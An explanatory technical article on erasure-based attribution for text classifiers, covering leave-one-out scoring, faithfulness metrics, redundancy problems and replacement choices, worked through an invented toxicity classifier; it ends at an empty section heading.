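# Erasure-based attribution for text classifiers: finding the words behind a prediction by removing them

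## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to words?

Erasure-based attribution is a way of explaining why a text classifier gave a text a particular label. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why one comment was labeled toxic and another was not. Erasure-based attribution instead removes a word, runs the classifier again on the remaining text, and measures how much the output changes.

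Developers use the results to work out why a classifier makes errors, and moderators use them to answer users whose posts a filter has blocked. It also takes fairly little effort to use erasure to check whether a classifier's predictions depend on words it should ignore, such as the name of a religion.

### From tokens to a label

A classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists over several layers of computation, and ends with one number for the label in question. That number is the log-odds of the label, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the label's probability. Log-odds of zero mean even odds. Positive values favour the label, negative values count against it, and a fixed formula converts them back into a probability:

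p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The last step is a cut-off, commonly 0.5. If p is above it, the text gets the label.

A small invented classifier makes this concrete. Nobody trained it and no platform uses it, but its whole workings fit on one line, which is more than anyone can say of a real one. It reads the sentence "My gay neighbour is a stupid idiot" and computes how likely the sentence is to be toxic:

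log-odds = −2 + 1.5·[gay] + 3·max([stupid], [idiot])

A bracket equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Other words don't affect the sum. The "max" takes the larger of its two brackets, so one insult adds 3 and a second adds nothing. For the full sentence, the sum is −2 + 1.5 + 3 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.924. Removing words gives the following results.

| Words erased | Log-odds | Probability of "toxic" | Label |
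|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 0.924 | toxic |
| "gay" | 1.0 | 0.731 | toxic |
| "stupid" and "idiot" | −0.5 | 0.378 | not toxic |
| all three | −2.0 | 0.119 | not toxic |

The effect of erasing a word depends on whether one measures the log-odds, the probability or the label. Erasing "gay" from the full sentence lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and the probability by 0.19. Erasing it after the insults have been removed also lowers the log-odds by 1.5, but lowers the probability by 0.26, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The label doesn't change in either case.

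The 1.5 points for "gay" are a simplified example of a real defect. The word is not an insult, but hate-speech classifiers tend to learn a spurious link between the names of groups and the hateful class, as Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*.

### Attribution and erasure

An attribution gives each token a number that measures how much the token pushed the classifier towards a given label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the task as splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each input feature. This is narrower than explanation in general, which might be a rule or a similar example from the training data. It also concerns only the classifier, so an attribution for "toxic" can account for the 0.924 but can't show whether the sentence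 really is toxic.

Erasure is one way to produce such numbers. To erase a token is to remove it from the input or replace it with something that should carry no information. Both require a decision about how to represent a missing word. This is trivial for the invented classifier, since a bracket drops from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes. A real classifier has to process the altered text, which may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Its output may then change because the text is strange, but the change is attributed to the missing word. Other families of methods require other choices of this kind. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method avoids them, and that studies should report their assumptions next to their scores.

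### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose a moderator sees the example sentence with "stupid" and "idiot" highlighted, but not "gay". The highlighting looks right because those two words are the insults, and a person justifying the label would point to them too. A moderator who trusts it will never find out that "gay" also contributed to the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, terms that much later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the model's prediction. Confusing the two can do harm, as in their example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes a persuasive but incorrect explanation of how the model reached it.

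If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. People who don't already understand the model can only judge whether an explanation looks sensible, and those who do wouldn't need one. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions cannot measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached its predictions.

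They also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so the two will always diverge on some input. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a certain task or kind of text, but nobody can measure even that directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. It notes that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that the verdicts vary across tasks and models. The invented classifier is an exception because anyone can check an explanation against its formula.

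### What a prediction needs, and what is enough for it

Calling a word important can mean that the prediction would change without it, or that the prediction would stay the same as long as the word was kept. Balkır and colleagues call these properties necessity and sufficiency, and illustrate them with the sentence "I hate women". In a good hate-speech classifier, the word "women" should be necessary for the hateful label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, since mentioning women is not hateful.

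Erasure can test whether certain words are necessary for a prediction and whether they are sufficient for it. The first test erases those words and keeps the rest of the text, while the second keeps only those words.

In the example, "idiot" is sufficient for the label but not necessary. It gives a probability of 0.731 with every other word removed, but if it is removed and "stupid" remains, the log-odds stay at 2.5. The label requires at least one of the two insults, which is a fact about the pair and not about either word alone. The word "gay" is neither necessary nor sufficient (alone it gives a probability of 0.378), but it still raises the probability. A single number per token can't easily represent all of this.

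Some methods return sets of words. A flipping set is a set of tokens whose removal changes the predicted label, as removing "stupid" and "idiot" does here. A sufficient set keeps the prediction above a chosen threshold when all other tokens are removed. With a threshold of 0.5, "idiot" alone is sufficient. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any of its tokens would make it insufficient, and minimum if no smaller sufficient set exists.

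Scores and sets were both in use before neural networks took over text classification. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), scored each feature of an input by comparing the model's prediction with the one it would make if that feature's value were unknown. This suits a table with a modest number of columns. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), objected that a document classifier may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands to millions of words, and that thousands of scores for one web page still leave a manager guessing which combination of words led to the decision. They proposed instead an irreducible set of words whose removal changes the class, and gave an algorithm for finding it. They tested it on a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable pages, and one set for an adult site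 contained the word "welcome". This seemed odd until they recalled that such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), applied both ideas to neural networks. They scored single words and parts of the network's internal representation by erasing them, and trained a second program to look for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision.

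### Testing an attribution

Researchers also use erasure to evaluate attributions from any method. Common tests check whether the highest-ranked tokens affect the classifier's prediction as much as their scores imply.

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the predicted label's probability after the top-ranked tokens are removed. A large fall is good because it suggests that the classifier relied on those tokens.

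*Sufficiency* is the fall when one keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the tokens suffice.

Both formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. In the example, an attribution that ranks the two insults highest has a comprehensiveness of 0.924 − 0.378, or about 0.55, and a sufficiency of 0.924 − 0.731, or about 0.19. An attribution that ranks only "gay" highest does worse on both, with a comprehensiveness of about 0.19 and a sufficiency of about 0.55. A negative score means that the classifier became more confident after the removal. Both scores are still in regular use. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies the effects of removing some of a language model's attention layers, uses them to measure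 faithfulness.

Someone still has to choose how many tokens count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the passages people marked in each dataset. As an alternative, they calculated scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged them.

A *deletion curve* plots the classifier's output as tokens are removed one by one, from the highest attribution to the lowest. The faster the curve drops, the better the ranking. The usual summary is the average drop over all the steps, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

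One possible order is to remove "stupid", "idiot" and "gay", and then the four words that have no effect. The falls are 0, then 0.55, then 0.80 at each of the five remaining steps, for an average of 0.65. Although 0.65 looks far from perfect, it is the highest average any order can get on this sentence, and the lowest is 0.14.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best attainable score can differ widely between models. On one dataset it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. The difference depends partly on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues built two toy models with four inputs each. One joins its inputs in pairs by "or", so either member of a pair is enough, and the other joins them by "and", so both must be present. The highest possible comprehensiveness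 is 0.6 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model, whatever explanation method is used. (The "max" in the invented classifier is an "or".) They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best values possible for that model and that text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) makes a similar criticism of sufficiency, which works for ranking attribution methods against each other but leaves it unclear what a high or low score means in absolute terms.

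Rescaling does not correct for the gaps that removed words leave in the text. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve all run the classifier on texts with these gaps, and the output may fall because of the gaps themselves. *Remove and retrain* (ROAR) addresses this by removing the top-ranked share of features from every training and test example and training a new model from scratch on what is left. If the ranking is good, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after removing an equal share at random.

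Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) devised the test for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, and their control experiment is the best argument for it. They blanked out a random 90 per cent of each photograph in a large collection. The original network's accuracy fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on the blanked-out photographs reached about 64 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the original network pictures unlike those it was trained on, and only a small part came from lost information.

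ROAR has drawbacks. It takes a great deal of computation, it evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset rather than on a single sentence, and it tests retrained models instead of the model to be explained. It also works poorly when words carry the same information, as "stupid" and "idiot" do. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text by replacing tokens with a neutral mask, and give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy holds up and a perfectly faithful attribution looks no better than a random one. They therefore recompute the attribution after every round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" moves up the ranking once "great" is masked and is itself masked in a later round.

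## How does leave-one-out score a word?

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to get an attribution by erasure. It scores each token by how far the output falls when one erases that token alone:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Here x is the text and f(x) is the classifier's output for some label. The method puts each token back before removing the next, so every score compares the full text with the same text without one token. A score is positive if the token pushed the classifier towards the label and negative if it pushed the classifier away. In the example sentence, "gay" scores 0.924 − 0.731 = 0.193.

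### Choosing the scale

The formula doesn't specify what f measures. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, treats this choice as separate from how to remove a feature and how to turn the results into scores. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses the probability of the predicted label, which is easy to interpret. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses the difference in log-odds, following Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko.

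Li and colleagues use the relative change in log-likelihood. Let S be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. S is 0 if the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as the probability falls. The score is the proportion by which S grows when the token is gone:

score = (S without token i − S) / S

A score of 2 means that S has tripled. Their paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order, but scores computed that way can never exceed 1, and their tables contain scores as high as 104. Computing the score requires the correct label, which researchers have for a test set but a moderator usually doesn't have for a new post.

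The choice of scale matters most when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the invented classifier also had a term for threats, and the sentence contained a threat that added 5.5 to the log-odds. The total log-odds would then be 8 instead of 2.5, and the probability would be 0.9997. The word "gay" would still add 1.5, but its score would change as follows.

| Scale | Score of "gay" at log-odds 2.5 | Score of "gay" at log-odds 8 |
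|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Log-odds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Relative change in log-likelihood | 2.97 | 3.48 |

The bias nearly disappears on the probability scale because the probability has very little room to move, although the classifier treats the word exactly as before. The relative change in log-likelihood instead exaggerates the effect, because it divides by S, which is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.9 scores 104, while a fall of about the same size from 0.6 to 0.5 scores 0.36. Log-odds avoid both problems but are harder to explain to a user.

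Probabilities are also harder to interpret when there are more than two labels. They have to sum to 1, so a label can lose probability because the evidence for it got weaker or because the evidence for another label got stronger. Zintgraf and colleagues found an example in a photograph for which an image classifier's top three predictions were all kinds of elephant. Before the final step that converts raw scores into probabilities, much the same parts of the picture supported all three predictions. After that step, the ears stood out because they distinguished one kind of elephant from the others. Both results are correct, but the raw scores show what makes the picture look like this elephant, while the probabilities show why the classifier ranked it above the alternatives.

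### Cost and the gradient shortcut

Leave-one-out calls the model once for the full text and once for each token it removes, so a text of n tokens takes n + 1 calls. The example sentence takes 8 calls, and a review of 120 words takes 121. Methods that consider every combination of tokens need many more, since even seven words have 128 combinations, but the computation for leave-one-out still adds up if the model is large or there are many texts to explain.

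Feng and colleagues replace the n calls with a calculation from the gradient. A neural network represents token i as a list of numbers, its embedding e_i. The gradient g_i says how fast the output changes as each of those numbers changes. For a small change d to the embedding, calculus gives a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight line near the current input:

f(e_i + d) ≈ f(e_i) + g_i · d

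The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Now suppose that erasing the token means setting its embedding to zero. Then d = −e_i, and rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x without token i) ≈ g_i · e_i

The gradient approximation takes one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all the tokens, however long the text is. Feng and colleagues report that in their experiments it picked the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

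The shortcut won't always match the true score, because setting an embedding to zero is not a small change. In the invented classifier, we can treat the bracket for "gay" as a number that slides from 1 down to 0. The log-odds fall at a constant rate, so on that scale the shortcut gives exactly 1.5. The probability falls slowly at first and then faster. The shortcut uses the starting rate, 1.5·p·(1 − p), which gives 0.105, a little over half of the true 0.193. For the two insults the shortcut has no definite answer, because the maximum of two entries has no derivative where they are equal.

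The gradients of the probability and of the log-likelihood also shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in a related task, tracing a language model's output to documents in its training data. The usual training loss, negative log-likelihood, gives almost no gradient for a token that the model predicts confidently, even if that token expresses the fact that researchers want to trace. This is a good reason to compute the shortcut in log-odds when the classifier is confident.

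### Sentiment words in three networks

The best-known early application of leave-one-out to neural text classifiers is the 2016 study by Li and colleagues. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a running summary of it. The first, a plain recurrent network, reached 45.3 per cent accuracy. The second, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), has gates that control what the summary keeps and discards, and it reached 50.1 per cent. The third, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the sentence in both directions and reached 52.6 per cent, the best result on the task at the time.

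Li and colleagues erased each word in the test sentences and averaged its scores over all the sentences that contained it. The words with the highest averages were nearly all strong expressions of opinion. "Masterpiece" ranked first for both LSTMs (104 for the bidirectional one and 32 for the other), and "pathetic" ranked first for the plain network (8.3).

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
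|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

More accurate networks depended more on these words, with a few exceptions. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help an LSTM concentrate on words that carry sentiment. The LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark that the plain network ignored.

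The networks' scores are not fully comparable, because a score also depends on how confident the network was before the word was removed. If removing a word lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 1.5, the word scores about 1.5 when that label starts at a probability of 0.5, and about 3.5 when it starts close to 1. A network that is more often confident and right will therefore get higher scores for the same dependence on a word. This may explain part of the gap between the networks, though probably not a thirteenfold difference for "wonderful".

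The negative scores were arguably more useful. Li and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, so a negative score means that removing the word makes the network more accurate. The lowest score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance" by one of its actors. This score means that S fell by nine tenths, as it would if the probability of the correct label rose from 0.10 to 0.79.

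Sorting the sentences by their most negative word showed several kinds of error by the network. It treated words that describe a film's content as opinions about the film, such as "shame" in a positive review of a film that evokes shame. It failed to account for phrases that reverse a word's usual meaning, such as "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". It treated "i should be enjoying this" as a sign of enjoyment, and it misclassified sentences that concede a point before or after the main verdict, as the "revelatory" review does. This analysis requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so a developer could do the same with any classifier and a labeled test set.

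### When one word covers for another

The invented classifier shows where leave-one-out fails. Each insult scores 0 because the other one still adds its 3 points, so the insults score the same as "my", "is" and "a", which have no effect on the classifier's output. A moderator with only these scores would conclude that the classifier labeled the sentence toxic entirely because of the word "gay". But erasing "gay" does not change the label, while erasing both insults does.

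Each score correctly measures what happens when that one word is removed, but a score of zero doesn't show that the word played no part. Using log-odds doesn't help, since the insults score 0 on that scale too. *Explaining by Removing* warns more generally that when features carry overlapping information, removing them one at a time can give all of them scores near zero, even if they matter a great deal together.

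Recent experiments outside text classification confirm that redundancy is the cause. *TempShap* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, planted pairs of inputs that carried much the same information. Leave-one-out credited a pair with only about half of its joint value, and the shortfall disappeared once the correlation between the two inputs fell to 0.20. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested the extreme case by giving every agent in a team of language models an identical clone. Removing any one agent then made no difference because its clone could do the same work, so the leave-one-out scores fell to zero.

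Leave-one-out makes the reverse error when words have an effect only in combination. If the invented classifier used a "min" instead of a "max", it would add the 3 points only when both insults were present. The full sentence would still have a probability of 0.924, but erasing either insult would remove all 3 points, so each would score about 0.55. The two scores would add up to 1.09 because leave-one-out counts the same effect twice. That is more than the whole probability, and erasing both insults together would lower it by only 0.55. Leave-one-out scores can therefore add up to far less than the words' joint effect, as with the "max", or far more, as with the "min".

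One could instead add each word on its own to an empty sentence. In the original classifier, each insult then scores 0.61 and "gay" scores 0.26, which at least reveals the insults. But with the "min", adding a single insult has no effect, so the insults score zero, whereas leave-one-out counts them twice. Both procedures measure a word's effect in only one setting, with either all the other words present or none of them. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over the settings in between.

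Feng and colleagues found that a word's score can depend heavily on which other words are present, even in ordinary use. They repeatedly removed the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and recomputed the leave-one-out scores for a question-answering model. At one step, "advertisement" went from the most important word in the question to the least important after a single removal.

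### Scoring whole phrases

A partial remedy is to erase several neighbouring words together. In the example, the phrase "stupid idiot" scores about 0.55, which is the correct joint effect with either the "max" or the "min". Zintgraf and colleagues do something similar for images, because losing a single pixel should have little effect on a network's prediction. They erase overlapping square patches and give each pixel the average score of the patches that contain it. They found that single pixels did have a measurable effect, but the results were hard to interpret until the patches were larger.

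*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) uses a method called Sampling and Occlusion. It erases a phrase many times, each time with different words sampled for the surrounding text, and averages the changes in output, so the score depends less on one particular context. If half of the samples replaced "stupid" with something harmless and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, "idiot" would score about 0.27 instead of 0.

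Removing whole phrases only helps when the words that can each support the prediction without the other are close together. In "He is an idiot, and everyone in the street thinks he is stupid", the shortest phrase that contains both insults also contains almost everything else. Someone also has to decide which phrases to try. A text of 120 words has 7,260 sequences of one or more consecutive words, and most of them are not meaningful units. Even then, the score of a phrase doesn't show which of its words mattered.

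### Leave-one-out in current use

Despite these problems, people still use leave-one-out in its simplest form, as Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) do in *AISA*, a system for planning safer highway construction. They trained small neural networks to code accident reports, using 102,922 workplace injuries that people had already coded by event type, source of injury, nature of injury and body part. Accuracy ranged from 69 to 84 per cent across the four fields. To explain a prediction, the system deletes each word of the report in turn, reprocesses the text, and records the fall in the probability of the predicted code. It then highlights the most influential words in a different colour for each field.

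Smetana and colleagues describe the scores as exploratory. They also say that a score near zero means the prediction did not depend on that word, but this interpretation could mislead a safety officer when words are redundant. If a report says that a saw "severed" a worker's finger and later mentions the "amputation", either word alone may be enough for the network's prediction. In that case neither would be highlighted, because removing one leaves the other in place.

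The method also works with large language models, which many organisations now use as classifiers. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompt the model for a label. They look up the probability of each possible label as the next piece of text, rescale these probabilities to sum to 1, and score each word by deleting it. This requires only the model's output probabilities, not access to its internals.

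The study tested whether small changes to the text, such as typos, missing words and changes in word order, alter the explanations. It compared four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller networks from 2018 and 2019, across 64,800 cases. The top-scoring word changed in 47 per cent of cases for the small networks and in 12.5 per cent for the large models. Explaining a prediction took 64 times as much computation with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the 70-billion-parameter model.

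Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, and their way of handling ties is another reason for caution. When several words share the highest score, they choose one by a fixed rule, for instance the leftmost. If a model is so certain that no single deletion affects its probability, all the words tie at zero, and the rule may well choose the same word before and after a typo. The explanation then counts as stable although it contains no information. Zhang and colleagues checked that the gap persists when the predicted label stays the same, but that doesn't rule out ties. They also note that they can't separate the effects of model design from those of model size.

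### Cutting the cost for large models

Much recent work is about getting the same scores with less computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines three ways to do this when scoring the sentences or paragraphs that a language model has used to answer a question.

- **Reusing earlier work.** Most large language models process text from left to right, so their computations for the words before a deletion stay valid. Storing them should halve the work in theory, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. BERT reads in both directions, so this doesn't work for it.
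- **Starting with large units.** One scores whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs.
- **Using a smaller model.** Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion model of the same family. Even a model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.88.

Together these can make the scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues also found that a paragraph's score was nearly proportional to the sum of its sentences' scores (correlation 0.97). This suggests that sentences in the same paragraph were seldom redundant in that dataset. The dataset consisted of questions with supporting passages, so the same may not hold for single words in a short insult.

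*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which govern how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. Simply averaging these weights gives unreliable attributions, so the method runs some erasures and learns from them how much to count each part of the attention mechanism. It does about as well as approaches that require many erasures for each text, with much less computation.

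Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) improve on the gradient shortcut in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They point out that a straight-line approximation can underestimate the effect of a deletion, as it does for "gay", and they add higher-order terms to account for the curve. In the invented classifier, one term gives 0.105, two give 0.172 and three give 0.195, while the true value is 0.193. Calculating these terms exactly for a real model would take far too much computation, so they estimate them by probing the model in random directions, and they run the actual deletion for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

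They prove that the number of model calls this takes depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the text, provided that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. They also prove that no method that queries the model in the same way can do substantially better. Their only experiment was a small one, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 12 passages, and they say that deleting each passage in turn might have been quicker in that case.

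Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, ask the language model which words mattered most to its classification. They found that having the model consider altered versions of the text as it reasons can help. Asking the model takes far fewer calls than leave-one-out, but its account of its own decision may be wrong, so they measure the importance of the named words with a "decision changing rate".

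Faster ways of computing leave-one-out scores don't fix the problem with redundancy, because the scores they approximate already have it. Starting with large units can make it worse. If two paragraphs each contain an insult that is enough on its own to produce the label, both paragraphs score close to zero, and the procedure may discard them before scoring any of their sentences.

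## What should stand in place of an erased word?

Erasing a word from a classifier's input requires choosing what to put in its place, if anything. This choice affects the scores and sometimes determines which attribution method looks best.

### What each replacement measures

| Replacement | What the classifier processes instead |
|---|---|
| Nothing (delete the word and close the gap) | A shorter text |
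| Zero vector or padding token | The same text with filler in one position |
| Unknown token | The same text with one unrecognisable word |
| Mask token | The same text with one hidden word |
| Average embedding | The same text with a blend of many words in one position |
| A language model's guesses | Several complete texts, each with a different plausible word |

Deletion shows what the classifier would do if the writer had left the word out, which is probably what most people want to know. The example sentence is still good English without "gay", but removing "neighbour" leaves "My gay is a stupid idiot", which few people would write. Deletion also moves every later word one place to the left and means splitting the remaining text into tokens again. For these two reasons, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and instead changes the attention mask,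 a setting that stops the model from using chosen tokens when it processes the others.

Replacing a word with a padding, unknown or mask token keeps its position, so it measures how the classifier responds when there is a word in that place but no information about which one. This works only if the classifier treats the token as missing information, and classifiers usually aren't trained to do that. Padding extends short texts to the length of the longest one in a batch, so it rarely appears in the middle of a sentence. An unknown token stands for words outside the vocabulary, and a classifier may have learned that such words are often, say, misspelt insults. The mask token is used in the first stage of training models such as BERT, when they learn language by guessing hidden words, but normally not in the later training that turns them into classifiers.

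The average embedding, which is meant to represent a typical word, is not itself a word. Suppose the invented classifier reads "My neighbour is an ___" and half of the words that could fill the gap are insults. Averaging these words sets the insult bracket to 0.5, which gives log-odds of −0.5 and a probability of 0.378. Filling in each word separately gives a probability of 0.731 for the insults and 0.119 for the rest, which average to 0.425. Using a language model's guesses follows the second approach. It measures how the output for the actual text differs from the output expected from the other words alone.

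### The out-of-distribution objection

Neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that this inflates the scores of unimportant words when padding replaces them. Researchers had already raised the same objection for images. In Kim and colleagues' example, a classifier rates the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers the probability to 0.890, so leave-one-out gives the comma a score of 0.089, as if it were evidence that the reviewer liked the film. But when the word "a" replaces the comma, the probability is 0.977, so the fall seems to come from the padding and not from the loss of the comma.

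In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument doesn't go far enough. If the goal is to explain a particular trained classifier, they say, replacing the comma undoubtedly caused the fall. A classifier trained on sentences with padding in the middle might have reacted differently, but it would be a different classifier.

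People expect an attribution to reflect what the classifier has learned from its training data about a word as evidence for a label. Hase and colleagues object that the training data contain no texts with gaps, so the classifier's output for such a text depends partly on the random starting values of the network's parameters and on settings that its developers chose for other reasons. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey different information from what people expect.

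They illustrate this with a version of BERT trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If a mask token replaces the word, the word's score is the classifier's output for the word minus its output for the mask token. The classifier has never seen the mask token in training, so its output for that token is more or less arbitrary. If that output is 0.3 after one training run and 0.7 after another, a neutral word with an output of 0.5 scores +0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, although both classifiers have learned the same thing about the word. The words keep the same ranking here because the same number is subtracted each time, but in longer texts the effect of a mask can vary with its position and the surrounding words.

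### Training the classifier on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues train the classifier on texts with missing words, so that erased texts resemble its training data. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

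To find out how much the special training helped, the researchers removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from test texts at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for each type of replacement, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. In classifiers with ordinary training, the mask token and the attention mask did best. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse than mask tokens, and deletion was up to 5 points worse than the attention mask. After the special training, accuracy on these texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

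Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses is meant to produce realistic text, but it regularly left the classifier's accuracy more than 10 points below what the best option achieved. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, however. If 80 per cent of a positive review is missing, the guesses may well turn it into a fluent negative one, and the classifier is then marked wrong for labelling it negative.

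The special training also changed scores on the standard tests of attributions. Hase and colleagues found that it lowered comprehensiveness scores by up to 24 points when they chose the words by random search. Much of an ordinary classifier's high score may therefore come from its reaction to gaps. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring an ordinary classifier on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

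Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) tested a later version of the remedy in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking a random share of tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Training sometimes took about twice as long, but accuracy on ordinary texts did not suffer. The clearest evidence that the method worked comes from texts with every token masked, where a classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. Classifiers with masked training reached that baseline, while those with ordinary training fell below it. In a statistical test of the networks' internal activations, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only after masked training, apart from a few datasets at 100 per cent masking.

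Both remedies have to be in place before anyone uses the classifier. They don't help a moderator explain a decision that a filter has already made, because a retrained filter might have decided differently.

### Averaging over a language model's guesses

Kim and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and make the altered texts more realistic. Their method, input marginalization, replaces the missing output with a weighted average:

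p(y | x without token i) = Σ p(w | x without token i) · p(y | x with w in position i)

Here y is the label and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. With a mask token in position i, BERT estimates how likely each of its 30,522 tokens is to appear there. The classifier then runs on the text with each candidate in that position, and its outputs are averaged, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The score is the log-odds for the original text minus the log-odds for this average.

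In the example sentence, suppose a language model assigns "gay" a likelihood of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among neutral words such as "new" and "old". The average prediction is 0.2 × 0.924 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.770, so "gay" scores 0.154 on the probability scale, compared with 0.193 for deletion. The two insults still score 0 because marginalization makes the altered text more realistic but does not correct for redundancy.

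The full sum would need more than 30,000 runs of the classifier for each token, while deletion needs only one. Kim and colleagues found that they could ignore candidates with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. This left 791 candidates on average, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum.

A marginalization score compares a word with its likely alternatives. In one negative review, "bit" softened the word "disappointing", so it received a negative score for the negative label. An alternative such as "very" would have made the criticism harsher. Replacing "bit" with padding did not reveal this softening effect. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalization and 0.175 with padding.

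Kim and colleagues also drew deletion curves for 700 film-review sentences, but replaced the top-ranked tokens with BERT's guesses instead of removing them. They stopped after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Marginalization scored 0.497, the unknown token 0.517 and padding 0.528.

The scores depend on the language model as well as the classifier. After Kim and colleagues gave BERT extra training on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed.

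### The re-test

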